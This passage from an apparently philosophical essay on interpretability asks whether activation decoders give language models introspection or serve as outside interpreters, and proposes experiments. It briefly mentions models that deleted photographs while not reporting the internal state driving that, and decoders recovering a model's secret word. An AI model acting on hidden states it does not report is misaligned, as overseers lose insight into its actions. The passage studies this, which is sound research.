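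The boundary is also uncertain because the lens has directions only for single tokens. A concept that takes several tokens might look unreportable even though the model could report it. The researchers take no position on whether reportable states involve experience, so their division between reportable and unreportable states need not match Mendelovici's division between conscious states and tracking representations.

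Splitting Ferrara's pain direction in the same way would be a useful next step. If the part outside the J-space made the models delete photographs and the part inside had little effect, that would help explain why the models acted on the state but did not report it.

### A substitute for introspection, or an outside interpreter

One view is that a decoder stands in for introspection. Training corrects the decoder until its words depend on activations, much as Jones corrected Dick, and this gives the model a form of self-description that its ordinary training did not provide. The best evidence for this view is a correct description of something absent from both the text and the decoder's training examples, such as a model's secret word. The decoder is also often a copy of the model, which supports the view because Karvonen and colleagues cite research in which models explained their own computations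 better than a different model could.

However, Geiping points out that such decoders are separate from the main model, which has no access to their outputs. Once Dick can tell that he is angry, he can decide to leave the room, but a model gains no such ability when someone else decodes its activations. The decoder is therefore more like a brain scanner that describes its readings very well in words.

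The view would become more plausible if the model could use the descriptions itself. Researchers could give the model descriptions of its own run and test whether it corrects its mistakes more often than when it receives descriptions of another run. Keeping the visible text fixed, as Ferrara did, would rule out the possibility that the model inferred its states by rereading the text. A model that passed this test with unfamiliar states, and did better than a different model with the same training, would have something much closer to introspection.

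On the rival view, the decoder is an outside interpreter, like Davidson's interpreter of Kurt, and its words have content only because people mean something by them. The history of "rabbit" supports this view, and so does the decoder that supplied favourite foods from its own knowledge. The view fits current decoders better, because the model being described takes no part in producing or using the description.

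An interpreter can still be right. A thermometer measures a temperature that doesn't depend on the scale people chose. Similarly, the words of a description may get their meaning from us even if the state it describes had its content before anyone decoded it.

Researchers could test how far the labels determine the description by training two decoders on the same activations. Every true sentence in the training set would also be widely accepted, but one decoder would learn to say "true" and the other "widely accepted". If each kept its own wording when tested on popular falsehoods and obscure truths, and their descriptions predicted the model's behaviour equally well, that would suggest the wording came from the labels. If edits based on the two descriptions changed different answers, the difference in wording would also reflect something in the network.
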